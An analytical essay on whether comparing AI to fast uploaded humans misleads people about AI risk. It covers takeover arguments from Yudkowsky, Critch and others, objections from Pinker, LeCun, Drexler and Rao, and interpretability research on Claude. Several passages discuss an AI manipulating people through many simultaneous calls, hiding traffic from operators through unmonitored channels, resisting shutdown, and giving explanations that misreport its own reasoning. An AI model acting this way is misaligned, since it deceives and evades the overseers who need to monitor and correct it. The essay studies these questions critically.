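A project might last 100 days, with 90 spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for deliveries and experiments. If the thinking were 100 times faster, it would take 0.9 days and the whole project would take 10.9, about nine times faster than before. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the 10 days of waiting, so the project could never finish more than ten times faster.

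| Share of the task that is thinking | Gain from a 100-fold speed-up | Gain from a 10-million-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |
| 99.9999% | 100 times | about 900,000 times |

For most practical work, then, it hardly matters whether the speed-up is 100 or 10 million. A project that would take a person a year could include only about three seconds of waiting and still get half the benefit of a 10-million-fold speed-up. Mathematics might come close to that, but building a factory would not.

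*That Alien Message* allows for this more than its half a billion years of human time might suggest. Learning the aliens' psychology, persuading them to grant internet access and studying their network take 35 alien minutes. Nearly all of the remaining three days presumably goes on laboratory work, postal deliveries and the slow early stages of building machines. Even if all 35 minutes were thinking time, humans who thought ten times more slowly would have needed only about five extra hours, so Yudkowsky could have told almost the same story with a much smaller speed-up.

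In the Bankless transcript, a listener raises the physical objection with Yudkowsky, that an AI on the internet would still need humans to act for it. Yudkowsky answers by imagining a civilisation of a billion copies of John von Neumann, a famously quick mathematician, thinking at 10,000 times human speed. They would find human helpers "glacially slow" and would use them only to build faster equipment, such as the molecular factories that the engineer Eric Drexler has described. In terms of Amdahl's law, Yudkowsky expects the AI to speed up the slow physical steps as well as the thinking.

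David Hoffman, one of the hosts, objected that this relied on technology nobody had. Yudkowsky replied that it relied only on the AI being clever enough to invent it. That may be true, but it shifts the argument from the AI's speed to its intelligence. A story about fast thinking can't show whether a molecular factory is feasible or how many slow experiments it would take to develop one, because those are questions about chemistry and engineering.

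Physics also limits how fast the new equipment could move. One of Critch's critics gave the example of a military drone that must wait for a human operator before it fires. An AI in control could skip the wait, but the drone would fly no faster. Kinetic energy grows with the square of velocity, so making the drone fly 100 times faster would take at least 10,000 times the energy, which its motors couldn't deliver. The same critic accepted that an AI might still use ordinary drones far more effectively than a human commander.

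Another commenter found the human delay more worrying than reassuring. When thinking takes 0.9 days of a 10.9-day project, the other 10 days are the obvious place to cut, and people may spend some of them checking the work. A firm or an army that drops those checks will beat one that keeps them. The physical bottleneck may therefore slow an AI down while giving people a reason to remove safeguards.

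### A thousand conversations at once

Amdahl's law limits how soon a fast mind can finish one task, but the mind can work on other tasks while it waits. In the 100-day example, the project needs only 0.9 days of the mind's attention. The mind could start another project every 0.9 days and, once the first was complete, finish about 111 every 100 days. Each would still take 10.9 days from start to finish.

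One of Critch's commenters described how a fast AI of ordinary human ability might deal with people. It could hold thousands of phone calls at once and give each its full attention. It could look people up beforehand, approach each with a different pretext, and try someone else whenever it failed. It would never say something foolish for lack of time to think, because it could consider each sentence from several angles first. Another commenter added that a mind able to hold a thousand remote jobs would soon have the money to set up companies and hire people for physical work.

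This answers much of the physical objection with a speed-up of only about a thousand times. A single mind doing a thousand jobs also avoids a difficulty with Karnofsky's population of AIs, which would have to cooperate with one another.

But the projects have to be independent, because a thousand plans that all need the same laboratory would still have to be carried out in turn. The commenter who had asked for a specific attack that only an AI could carry out wasn't satisfied, and thought that an AI-led revolt still depended on too many humans. Thousands of simultaneous calls would also be hard to hide because they need a lot of bandwidth, so the AI would first have to find unmonitored channels or convince its operators that the traffic was harmless.

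### Too human, or too alien?

One reader of Critch's proposal complained that the slow-motion comparison suggests a mind that is human but faster. The reader was concerned about ontology, the set of concepts a mind uses to divide up the world. A trained system might use concepts that don't match ours, which could make it hard even to state a goal that it would interpret as we meant, and a slowed-down film doesn't show this problem.

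The same reader had done better by explaining eliciting latent knowledge, the research problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. If people train a system by rewarding answers that look right to them, it may learn to predict what a human would believe rather than report what it knows. Someone who understands this has learned something about training that a story about a sped-up human could not have taught them.

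Another commenter's experience suggests that listeners do fill the gap with human psychology. Policymakers who heard very short arguments for AI risk tended to reply that engineers should make the AI think like a human, or include it in the team of operators so it wouldn't feel the need to act against them. Those replies would make sense if the AI were a bright but resentful employee. Yudkowsky wouldn't endorse them, since he and his co-author Nate Soares reject anthropomorphism.

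A listener to the Fridman interview had the opposite complaint about the boxed-human story, that by placing the human among aliens it assumed AI would be alien to us. The listener proposed a human in a box in a human world instead, because people make AI systems and train them on human writing. In that version, the listener argued, a sped-up von Neumann, or even an army of them, would see the people outside as fellow humans and probably wouldn't kill everyone over a disagreement about factory farming.

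The listener supported this with an analogy from mathematics. Different methods for finding the highest point of a function tend to arrive at the same one, so perhaps evolution and machine training would produce similar minds from similar data. Another commenter replied that such methods find local peaks, and which peak they reach depends on where they start. Two different minds might predict human text equally well. The analogy therefore doesn't establish whether training on human data produces a human-like mind, and answering that question requires evidence from real systems.

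Replacing the aliens with humans is still a useful test of the story. A fast von Neumann among ordinary people would be just as hard to watch or outmanoeuvre, but there is much less reason to expect that he would want to overthrow them. Even so, living among fellow humans might not guarantee that he would leave them in control of their lives. In *Why Eliezer should agree to a follow up interview with Lex*, one participant cited the love and respect people feel for parents and teachers whose minds are failing, and another pointed out that loving sons and daughters still put their parents in retirement homes.

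Critch defended the slow-motion comparison by arguing that it assumes less than its rivals. A popular alternative is that humans don't show much respect for gorillas or ants, so we shouldn't expect AI to respect humans. Critch thought this relied on many assumptions about how the AI's mind works, while an advantage in speed would hold across most possible futures. The Bankless transcript has a good example of these assumptions. Yudkowsky points out that people keep cows because cows turn grass into meat, which we can't yet do ourselves, and that some people care about cows for reasons peculiar to human evolution. These reasons don't have to apply to how an AI treats humans.

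This defence works for the speed in Critch's picture but not for the claim that people end up as fuel. Critch supports that claim by noting how little regard human civilisation shows for plants, wildlife and insects, which is the gorilla argument again. One commenter doubted that a superintelligence would see the only species ever to have created one mainly as a source of carbon, especially when there are so many better sources. A slow-motion film can't settle that disagreement, because the answer depends on what the fast mind wants.

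## Does the comparison bring in human motives that an AI may lack?

Human motives are the easiest ones to imagine an uploaded person having, and this can cause two kinds of mistake about AI. Suppose a company keeps a fast upload shut in a computer for what feels to it like a century. A reader could easily expect both that it would come out resentful and hungry for power and that it would stop short of killing anyone, as almost anybody would. If a real AI had neither resentment nor a conscience, the first expectation would make the reader afraid of the wrong thing, and the second would leave the reader not afraid enough.

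### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Sceptics about AI risk have concentrated on the first mistake. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued for more than a decade that people who fear an AI takeover confuse being clever with wanting power. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and argues that this ability doesn't supply the goal. He attributes the existence of tyrants and serial killers to certain hormone-sensitive circuits that natural selection shaped in one species of primate. People who expect the same behaviour from robots, he writes, "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

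Pinker set out the reasoning he was attacking more fully in a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. People assume that a machine more intelligent than humans would domesticate or exterminate us, because we have done this to many less intelligent animals. Pinker replies that human intelligence comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because it evolved through competition, and that a machine with a different history needn't have those goals.

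The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a similar case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal to dominate others but don't make it want to. Their best evidence is that female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight over mates. The sexes presumably don't differ much in intelligence, so something else must explain the fighting, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone. They add that AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct. LeCun remains confident, and an October 2026 article by Forlini is headlined *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

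This is a serious objection to explaining AI risk through emulation. A copy of a whole brain would include the circuits Pinker describes, so a listener would have good reason to expect an upload to be ambitious or vengeful, but that reason doesn't apply to a trained system.

However, the separation of intelligence from goals is also a standard premise of the case for AI risk, where Bostrom calls it the orthogonality thesis. It implies that intelligence doesn't bring kindness any more than it brings a wish to dominate. To be reassuring, Pinker and LeCun's argument also needs a claim about who chooses the goals. Zador and LeCun write that intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it, and Pinker expects engineers to build in safeguards with the common sense they apply to table saws. The biology of primates supports neither claim. Both contradict the second step of the basic argument,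 that nobody knows how to reliably give a powerful system a specific goal.

Pinker's 2015 essay also relied on progress being slow, with human-level AI "15-to-25 years away, just as it always has been". This part has aged badly. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Pinker's record of doubting each generation of language models in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. The letter contrasts early models' trouble adding one trophy to two on a table with the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. Faster progress leaves less time for trial and error, but it is not direct evidence of what motives the systems will have.

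### Seeking power as a means

Instrumental convergence answers the evolutionary objection even if the objection's biology is correct. A machine can have a use for resources and for staying switched on without wanting to dominate anyone.

Zador and LeCun's elephants can do harm without any drive to dominate. The peaceful females still need food, and a herd with no dominance hierarchy can wander onto a farm and destroy a season's crops in a night. Humans have likewise driven many species to extinction by clearing land for other purposes, with no wish to rule over the animals that lived there.

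Pinker's own example shows why the distinction matters. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of the forecast's endings, an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, finds that the remaining humans are in its way, and kills them with biological weapons. The plot may be implausible, but the AI kills people because they occupy space it could use, so an objection to the idea that machines would enjoy domination doesn't apply to it.

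*Tech Prophecy* describes an AI that is told to maintain the water level behind a dam and floods a town because it doesn't care who drowns. Pinker also calls such scenarios self-refuting. They require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but makes elementary blunders about what its makers meant. He still held a similar view in September 2026, when *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* called most doom scenarios preposterous, starting with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips, but accepted that AI has real dangers.

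Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree with part of this. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reject the story of an AI that wipes out humanity without realising that anyone would mind. They argue that a system good enough at predicting the world would know exactly what its operators meant, but they worry that it wouldn't care.

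Pinker anticipates something like this by arguing that intelligence includes the ability to choose actions that best satisfy conflicting goals. But a system can only balance the goals it has. A chess program weighs the safety of its king against the chance to win a piece, and getting better at this will never make it factor in its opponent's enjoyment. The dispute is over whether an AI would have human welfare among its goals. Pinker's point about testing is stronger because it doesn't assume that the machine is benevolent, though it does assume that a system behaves in tests as it would with real power.

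### Is a rational agent just a tidier human?

Eric Drexler, the engineer whose molecular factories Yudkowsky cited, makes a criticism that is harder to answer by appealing to instrumental convergence. He thinks AI safety researchers have adopted an "unconditional anthropomorphism", the unexamined assumption that any sufficiently capable problem-solving system will resemble an animal. An animal sees the world from a single viewpoint, carries out a single sequence of actions, and descends from ancestors that all had to survive long enough to reproduce. AI systems could share these features, but they don't have to.

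Drexler also applies this criticism to the rational agents of economics and decision theory, because theorists invented them as idealised models of human beings. The agent in the instrumental convergence argument lacks human anger and pride, but it is still one continuing individual that acts on lasting preferences about the world.

We can imagine intelligence organised in other ways. One program might propose fifty designs for a bridge, a second look for faults in them and a third estimate their costs. Each would stop when it had finished, and an engineer would choose among the results. Together the programs might design better bridges than any human could, yet it's hard to see why any of them would have a reason to keep itself running.

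The rational-agent model was first developed to describe humans, but that doesn't mean it fits only humans. Biologists borrowed game theory from economics and use it to predict the behaviour of animals that don't reason about strategy. A model applies wherever its assumptions are close enough to true. Commercial demand for systems that pursue goals is a reason to expect some AI systems to fit the rational-agent model.

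Drexler accepts that people could build AI systems that pursue open-ended goals over long periods, but he argues that this possibility has been mistaken for an inevitability. Instrumental convergence therefore still holds as a conditional claim that if people build such systems, those systems will have reasons to seek resources and keep running. The condition is easy to miss when the example is a brain emulation, because an upload is bound to be one continuing individual with memories and plans, as the person it came from was. Someone who starts from that example is unlikely to ask whether engineers could have built something equally useful without any such individual in it.

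### Does a dangerous AI need an inner life?

The writer Venkatesh Rao thinks the mistake comes earlier, in the words people use. His essay *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* accuses people who fear AI of taking traits they see in themselves, such as consciousness, intention and general intelligence, and imagining "super" versions of them in machines. Rao calls these pseudo-traits because he thinks the words refer to something real but are too vague to support an argument. He points out that a printed bus timetable could be said to think a thousand moves ahead, and that this doesn't make it a superior mind.

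Rao thinks a special fear of AI makes sense only if two things are true. First, there must be something it is like to be the AI, which is the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase for having a point of view and experiences. Second, the AI's experience must connect it to reality better than ours does. In Rao's view, people who fear AI argue about the second condition and forget to establish the first.

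Rao grants that a computer could meet the first condition. He imagines engineers replacing a salamander's neurons one by one with silicon circuits that do the same job, until the whole brain is artificial. He sees no good reason why the salamander's experience must disappear along the way, or why it couldn't. But he doubts that a model trained on text from the internet has any experience at all. A child learns to separate itself from the world because it meets an actual world, where some things are close enough to touch and others are far away. Rao considers the internet a junk heap of recorded sensations and sentences that gives a model no such world to discover. He finds robots with bodies more promising, although he thinks the chance that they will ever pose a distinctive alignment problem is about the same as the chance that ghosts are real.

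Rao's salamander is close to a very small emulation, and his reasoning implies that an upload would be a much better candidate for an inner life than a language model. The upload would begin with the memories of somebody who had spent decades in a body. People who go from thinking about the upload to thinking about a trained system may assume, without noticing, that the system has an inner life too, and Rao is right to ask what justifies that assumption.

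The argument is less convincing as a reason not to worry about AI. The harm a system can do depends on its behaviour, which is why Chalmers could leave consciousness out of his argument about superintelligence. Rao would have to show that a system without coherent experience must also be incompetent. He suggests this when he compares the worst that such a model might do to a psychotic person attacking someone with a brick. But he was writing about GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and the comparison is hard to reconcile with the thousands of agents that later solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

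One reader replied to Rao with a version of the emulation argument. The reader asked whether Rao believed that nobody would ever build capable AI with robot bodies, that such AI would certainly not want to crush humanity, or that it couldn't if it wanted to. The reader rejected all three claims. Against the third, the reader argued that engineers would eventually run essentially the same algorithms as John von Neumann's brain, 100 times faster and in billions of copies. This is a good argument about what machines could do, but it gives no reason to think they would want to do harm. On that point, the reader relied on the separate claim that nobody has solved the alignment problem.

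### Kasparov's mistake

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer that played superbly without the motives a human would have needed. In 1989 an interviewer asked the chess champion Garry Kasparov whether a computer would ever be world champion. Kasparov called the idea ridiculous, saying that "a machine will always remain a machine" and that none would ever beat him. In 1996 he played Deep Blue, which surprised him in the first game by giving up a pawn for a long-term advantage. He called the sacrifice "a wonderful and extremely human move". He won that match but lost the rematch in 1997.

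Deep Blue chose its chess moves by searching an enormous number of possible continuations and scoring the resulting positions with a fairly simple formula. Sacrifices that people call inspired tend to win, so a search for winning moves will find some of them without the program becoming more human. Deep Blue had no love of chess and no desire to prove itself. A young player who lost those feelings would probably stop improving, but Deep Blue's method didn't depend on them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that expecting it to play badly without these feelings is like expecting a robotic arm to fail because it has no blood.

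They call Kasparov's error mechanomorphism, the assumption that an AI must behave like a stereotypical mindless machine. They consider it closely related to anthropomorphism, since both assume that a mind can only work in the human way. That belief leads people to conclude either that a capable machine is like a person or that a machine unlike a person can't be capable.

Deep Blue shows that a system can pursue an outcome very effectively without feeling anything about it, but not that such a system would be dangerous. Its programmers gave it a goal that concerned only the chessboard. It never tried to get more electricity or keep Kasparov from leaving, because it couldn't represent either. The argument from instrumental convergence would apply only to an AI that had a goal involving the wider world and knew enough to plan there.

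To their credit, Yudkowsky and Soares apply their standard even to arguments that would help their own cause. They reject the claim that AIs will turn on humanity because people made them work hard without pay. A machine could be very intelligent without the brain circuits that make humans care about fairness and revenge. They expect instead a strange new kind of entity that would probably be indifferent to people and might kill them as a side effect of something else. But ruling out two bad ways of predicting an AI's behaviour doesn't establish this prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares recognise this, since they say that one has to look at how developers make an AI and how it behaves.

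### Is the boxed-human story an exception?

The same supplement warns against predicting an alien's behavior by imagining oneself in its place. Its example is the old pulp magazine covers that showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a beautiful woman. The artists probably had no theory of why the monster would find a human attractive. They imagined looking at the woman, found her attractive themselves, and gave the monster the same reaction.

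Yet Yudkowsky's story about a human in a box asked Lex Fridman to do something very similar.

Strictly speaking, the boxed-human story doesn't contradict Yudkowsky and Soares, who advise great care in taking an alien's perspective but don't forbid it. The story is about what a fast, clever prisoner could do, and it assumes that the prisoner wants to change the aliens' world. If Fridman had thought of earning money online and hiring someone to build a machine, an AI with quite different aims could presumably do that too, since a plan can work whatever the planner's motives.

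But listeners don't keep the two questions apart. To think of an escape plan, they have to imagine wanting to escape, and they will draw on their own likely motives, such as loneliness or anger at their captors. They will also leave out plans that would disgust them, so the story may make the AI seem both too vengeful and too merciful. Yudkowsky could reduce the problem by telling listeners the prisoner's goal and choosing one no human would care about. Listeners would then have to work out which plans served that goal, relying much less on their own feelings.

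### A human without the prosocial instincts

Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher, offers a qualified defence of human comparisons in *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* (2025). Herd points out that humans already have most of the properties that worry people about advanced AI. They understand their own situation, pursue goals stubbornly, solve new problems, deceive one another, and seek money and influence as means to other ends. They are also unpredictable, and can be dangerous roughly in proportion to their abilities. Someone who thinks of AI as a kind of person will therefore expect all of these properties, none of which they would expect from a kind of word processor.

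Herd holds only "weakly" that these benefits outweigh the harm. Humans also have prosocial instincts, such as empathy and concern for approval, which Herd thinks AI systems lack, and Herd's condition is that anyone who compares AI with people should stress this difference. For public use, Herd suggests saying that people will probably develop AI that resembles humans in having goals and solving problems independently, "but missing our prosocial instincts".

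The condition is based largely on the work of Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI. Byrnes argues that much of the human brain learns from experience, while older structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate signals about which experiences are good or bad. Social instincts depend on some of those signals. A child learns its society's customs, but it wouldn't care about other people's feelings in the usual way without inborn mechanisms that make their approval pleasant and their suffering unpleasant.

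If this is right, teaching an AI about ethics won't be enough to make it good. A psychopath can know what other people consider wrong. Herd cites psychopaths as evidence that the innate mechanisms can be weak or absent in people of normal intelligence. Herd estimates that psychopaths make up 5 to 10 percent of the population, although estimates vary widely with the definition. Herd also says that these mechanisms are hard to reverse-engineer, so developers can't simply copy them into an AI.

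An upload of an ordinary person would already have human motives, including a conscience, provided that the scan captured the older brain structures accurately. This is the clearest way that comparing AI to an emulation can make AI seem safer than it is. The audience imagines a mind with a conscience, and the speaker has to remember to say that an AI may lack one.

Having the instincts may not be enough, though. When one commenter argued that slavery and the genocide of Native Americans came from false beliefs, not psychopathy, Herd replied that such atrocities have several causes: some instigators are psychopaths, many ordinary participants adopt convenient beliefs about their victims, and others go along because resisting would endanger their families. Herd concluded that humans don't reliably behave well outside the society that keeps them in check, and an AI wouldn't live in that society.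 The commenter answered that a language model has no peer group to pressure it, which would remove one cause of atrocities as well as one restraint.

Another commenter worried that human-like AI would have the opposite effect from the one Herd hopes for, because some people have already fallen in love with chatbots and are unlikely to become more cautious as the chatbots become more lifelike. Herd accepted that some users would be blinded but expected others to notice the systems doing strange and alarming things. Herd also admitted that the overall result was hard to predict.

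Herd's formula, "a human without prosocial instincts", is also in tension with the lesson that Yudkowsky and Soares draw from chess. Kasparov went wrong by picturing the computer as a human player with some abilities removed. Herd's formula likewise describes a human with something removed, in this case a psychopath. It drops the most dangerous assumption, that an AI has prosocial instincts, but keeps most other human traits. Psychopaths get bored, enjoy comfort and often like admiration. They may also be impulsive, which gets many of them caught. An AI need not have any of these traits.

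### Changing only the motives

Varying one detail of a thought experiment at a time, as Dennett advises, can show how much the motives matter. Suppose every version has a digital mind with internet access, running on computers that belong to somebody else. It thinks 100 times faster than a human and has 1,000 copies, which gives it 100,000 years of thinking time per calendar year.

In the first version, the mind is an upload of an ordinary, fairly decent person. Its owners could read only a tiny fraction of what it wrote, and it could earn a lot of money. It would probably object to being shut down, as most people would. But it would be reluctant to hurt anyone, and there is no strong reason to expect it to try to rule the world. The main worry is that it might change over many years in unusual surroundings, away from the people who would normally tell it when it was behaving badly.

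If the uploaded person is instead selfish, the upload collects money and influence for its own benefit and resists shutdown more fiercely. Yet people deal with selfish individuals every day by paying them, threatening them with punishment, or appealing to their reputations. A selfish upload might also quarrel with its copies, because each would want a fortune for itself.

Taking away the prosocial instincts makes a larger difference. Guilt and sympathy no longer restrain the upload, so it decides whether to harm people by what it would gain or lose. It may keep its promises while its owners can punish it for breaking them. Once it is powerful enough to ignore punishment, people are safe only while it has a use for them. It still has human tastes, so a world under its control would probably contain music and good food, if only for its own enjoyment.

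A final version of the comparison replaces the person with an agent that wants to extend a list of prime numbers for as long as possible. It doesn't resent its owners and would take no pleasure in ruling them. But it has a use for every computer and power station on Earth, and a reason to resist shutdown unless it expects someone else to continue the list. Its copies have no reason to quarrel, since none of them cares which one finds the next prime. Karnofsky's scenario needs copies that cooperate, so a listener who imagines a crowd of humans may underestimate how well the copies would work together.

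| Conclusion about the fast, copied mind | Ordinary person | Selfish person | No prosocial instincts | Open-ended non-human goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People would struggle to monitor it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It would seek money and influence | To some extent | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a means |
| It would resist a shutdown | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless others would continue its work |
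| It might want revenge | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| Conscience would restrain it | Usually | Sometimes | No | No |
| Its copies would share an aim | Partly | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
| A world it ran would contain things people value | Yes | Some | Some | Only by accident |

The conclusion about monitoring holds in every version, so a speaker can use an upload to support it without worrying much about psychology. Resistance to shutdown also remains throughout, but the reason changes from fear of death to having a use for more time. Conscience is missing from the last two versions, and the desire for revenge is missing only from the last. A speaker therefore can't use an ordinary upload to argue that an AI would show people no mercy, or instrumental convergence to argue that it would hate them.

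Now suppose the agent instead wants only the first million prime numbers and then stops. A laptop can find those in about a second, so taking over power stations would gain the agent almost nothing, though it might still find uses for more computers if it wanted ever greater certainty that its list was correct. This goal is just as alien as the previous one, and the agent is just as fast and numerous. The earlier version was dangerous because its goal had no natural end, which can also be true of human ambitions.

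## How human are AI systems trained on human text?

Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing. Some people expect the result to be much more like a person than like a hypothetical AI that lists prime numbers for ever. Others expect the resemblance to be superficial. The objection that emulation hides how alien an AI could be depends on who is right, because an upload would represent trained systems fairly if they turned out to be human-like internally.

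### Copying a brain and learning from text

An upload would inherit one person's hunger and sympathy, along with traits nobody chose, such as a fear of dogs or a habit of losing track of long sums. It would lack the original body and any detail finer than the engineers chose to model.

Developers of a language model start with a neural network whose connection strengths are random numbers. In the first stage, called pre-training, the network reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be only part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the connections to make the word that actually came next more probable. Over a whole text, it tries to reduce the penalty

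$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the word at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability the network gave it. A word that the network considered a one-in-two chance adds 0.69 to the penalty, while a one-in-a-hundred chance adds 4.6.

The pre-training formula scores a network only on its probabilities, so two networks that give the same probabilities get the same score, even if only one of them works like a brain. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, pre-training rewards simulation but does not test for emulation. A human-like mechanism could still develop if it were the easiest way to predict well.

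Predicting a person is also a different task from being one. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an alien actress, who has to be cleverer than the people she plays. Suppose a man orders tea 70 percent of the time and coffee the rest. A copy of him only has to order a drink, but a predictor has to get the 70 percent right. Running the copy about 2,100 times would usually give an estimate within two percentage points. But a network has to produce its estimate in one go, for every writer in its training data, so it may well need methods that none of those writers use.

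Pre-training should preserve whatever leaves a trace in writing, including a good deal of psychology. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story in which Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. A model that had only been pre-trained continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. To predict such behavior reliably, a network needs some representation of what David wants, but it has no similar need to reproduce the brain chemistry of ambition.

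In the second stage, post-training, developers give the model conversations between a user and an "Assistant" and reinforce the answers they prefer. This moves the system further from any particular person, since the Assistant isn't based on a real one. An upload would already have a fully formed character, so its makers wouldn't need this stage.

### Behaviour, mechanism and motive

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) recommends separating a system's visible behaviour from claims about its underlying capacities, and examining those capacities one at a time. Three kinds of similarity matter for a comparison with emulations. A system is similar to a human in behaviour if it does the same things in the same circumstances, in mechanism if it does them by the same internal process, and in motive if it pursues the same ends, including in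 untested circumstances.

Even people, who share the same kind of brain, can behave the same way for different reasons. An honest shop assistant and one who is only afraid of the security cameras behave identically while the cameras work, but the second may steal if they break.

| Conclusion drawn from an uploaded human | What a trained system would need to share with humans |
|---|---|
| Software could do any job that people do on a computer | Behaviour, at least in its results |
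| Fast copies would be hard to monitor | Nothing beyond enough ability to be worth monitoring |
| It would seek money and resist shutdown as means to its goals | Behaviour, in the form of long-term planning; its goals can be non-human |
| It would make the mistakes a person would make | Mechanism |
| Its explanations of its own reasoning would be as reliable as a person's | Mechanism |
| It might take revenge for bad treatment | Motive, or behaviour that imitates the motive |
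| Conscience would restrain it when nobody could punish it | Motive |

The reassuring conclusions need a much closer resemblance to humans than most of the alarming ones do, as the last two rows illustrate. A system that merely acts out resentment can do as much damage as one that feels it, because a single act of sabotage may be enough. But a conscience has to work every time, including in situations where no one has seen how the system behaves.

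### Adding 36 and 59

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a well-known example of a gap between behaviour and mechanism. Researchers examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku model while it added 36 and 59. They looked for features, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features triggered others.

The model added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One used approximate values of the two numbers to estimate a sum near 92. The other used only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation was the method taught in school, in which you add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

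Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them. A reader of the conversation would have seen a correct answer and a sensible explanation, with no hint that the model had used a different method. The finding is limited because Anthropic's tools capture only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and may introduce some patterns of their own.

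Other models do something similar. *ADAG* (2026) traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. When the model added 18 and 24, one group of components responded to answers near 42 and another to even answers. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presented evidence of separate circuits for each digit position, which sounds closer to the school method. But it concluded that nobody yet had a unified account of how language models do arithmetic.

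The mechanism matters most when a problem differs from those in training. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a small Llama model trained on addition. Improving its internal representation of numbers didn't stop its accuracy from collapsing on longer numbers. A child who understands carrying can add twenty-digit numbers on paper. The model's good performance on familiar problems didn't guarantee a method that worked on unfamiliar ones. This isn't a limit on what AI can calculate, since larger systems can write out the steps or run a program.

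It's less clear that any of this is alien. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that people can also explain their decisions without access to the processes that produced them. Many people add 36 and 59 by adding 60 to 36 and subtracting 1. Anthropic's study compared the model's method with the model's explanation, but neither with a brain. It is strong evidence that a model can give a human-sounding explanation that doesn't match its method, but an upload might also be wrong about how it does sums.

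A model's reports about itself are sometimes informative. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that a report counts as introspection only if, among other things, it is accurate and depends causally on the internal state it describes. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is inaccurate, so it doesn't qualify. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers introduced disturbances into a model's internal activity and found components that affected whether the model reported a disturbance and where it said the disturbance was. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) interprets related work more sceptically. It argues that a model may describe its own internals better than another model can simply because it already works in the right format, which doesn't require introspection in the psychological sense.

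### The network and the character

Anthropic's study also found processes that look much more human. When researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness activated in each language. When the model had to rhyme with "grab it", it selected "rabbit" before starting the line. After the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" concept, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

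Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose the persona selection model to explain why AI assistants seem so human. In this model, pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They compare the network to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with fictional characters.

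Some of the evidence is behavioural. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. It's hard to see why post-training would have rewarded any of this, but the models could have learned it from the human text they were trained on.

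Anthropic has also found patterns of activity inside models, called persona vectors, that control character traits. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found emotional content in the activity of models that had only been pre-trained, as well as in the finished versions. Pre-training therefore seems to supply the representations of emotion, as the theory predicts. But representing fear is not the same as being afraid, since a novelist has to represent fear to write a frightened character but doesn't have to feel it.

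Language models also make mistakes that few people would, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, a Claude model answered no and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues compare this to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C because the author believes it. In their account, the network portrays a competent person inaccurately. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a defender could explain almost any strange behaviour as an inaccurate portrayal.

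Human writing also includes characters who aren't human. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about hiding its secret goal, the model continued it with "making paperclips", a cliché from stories about AI takeover. So a system that resembles a character in human writing may resemble a fictional AI such as HAL 9000. This is an important difference from an upload, which would have one actual person's history behind it.

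People also disagree about whether the network has aims of its own. One popular image depicts it as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the network plays the Assistant for inscrutable reasons and might one day stop. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment that doesn't fit either view very well. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the user would give the Assistant a probability puzzle; if tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water. The model completed the user's message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many versions of the test, the same model before post-training typically split close to evenly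 between the two outcomes.
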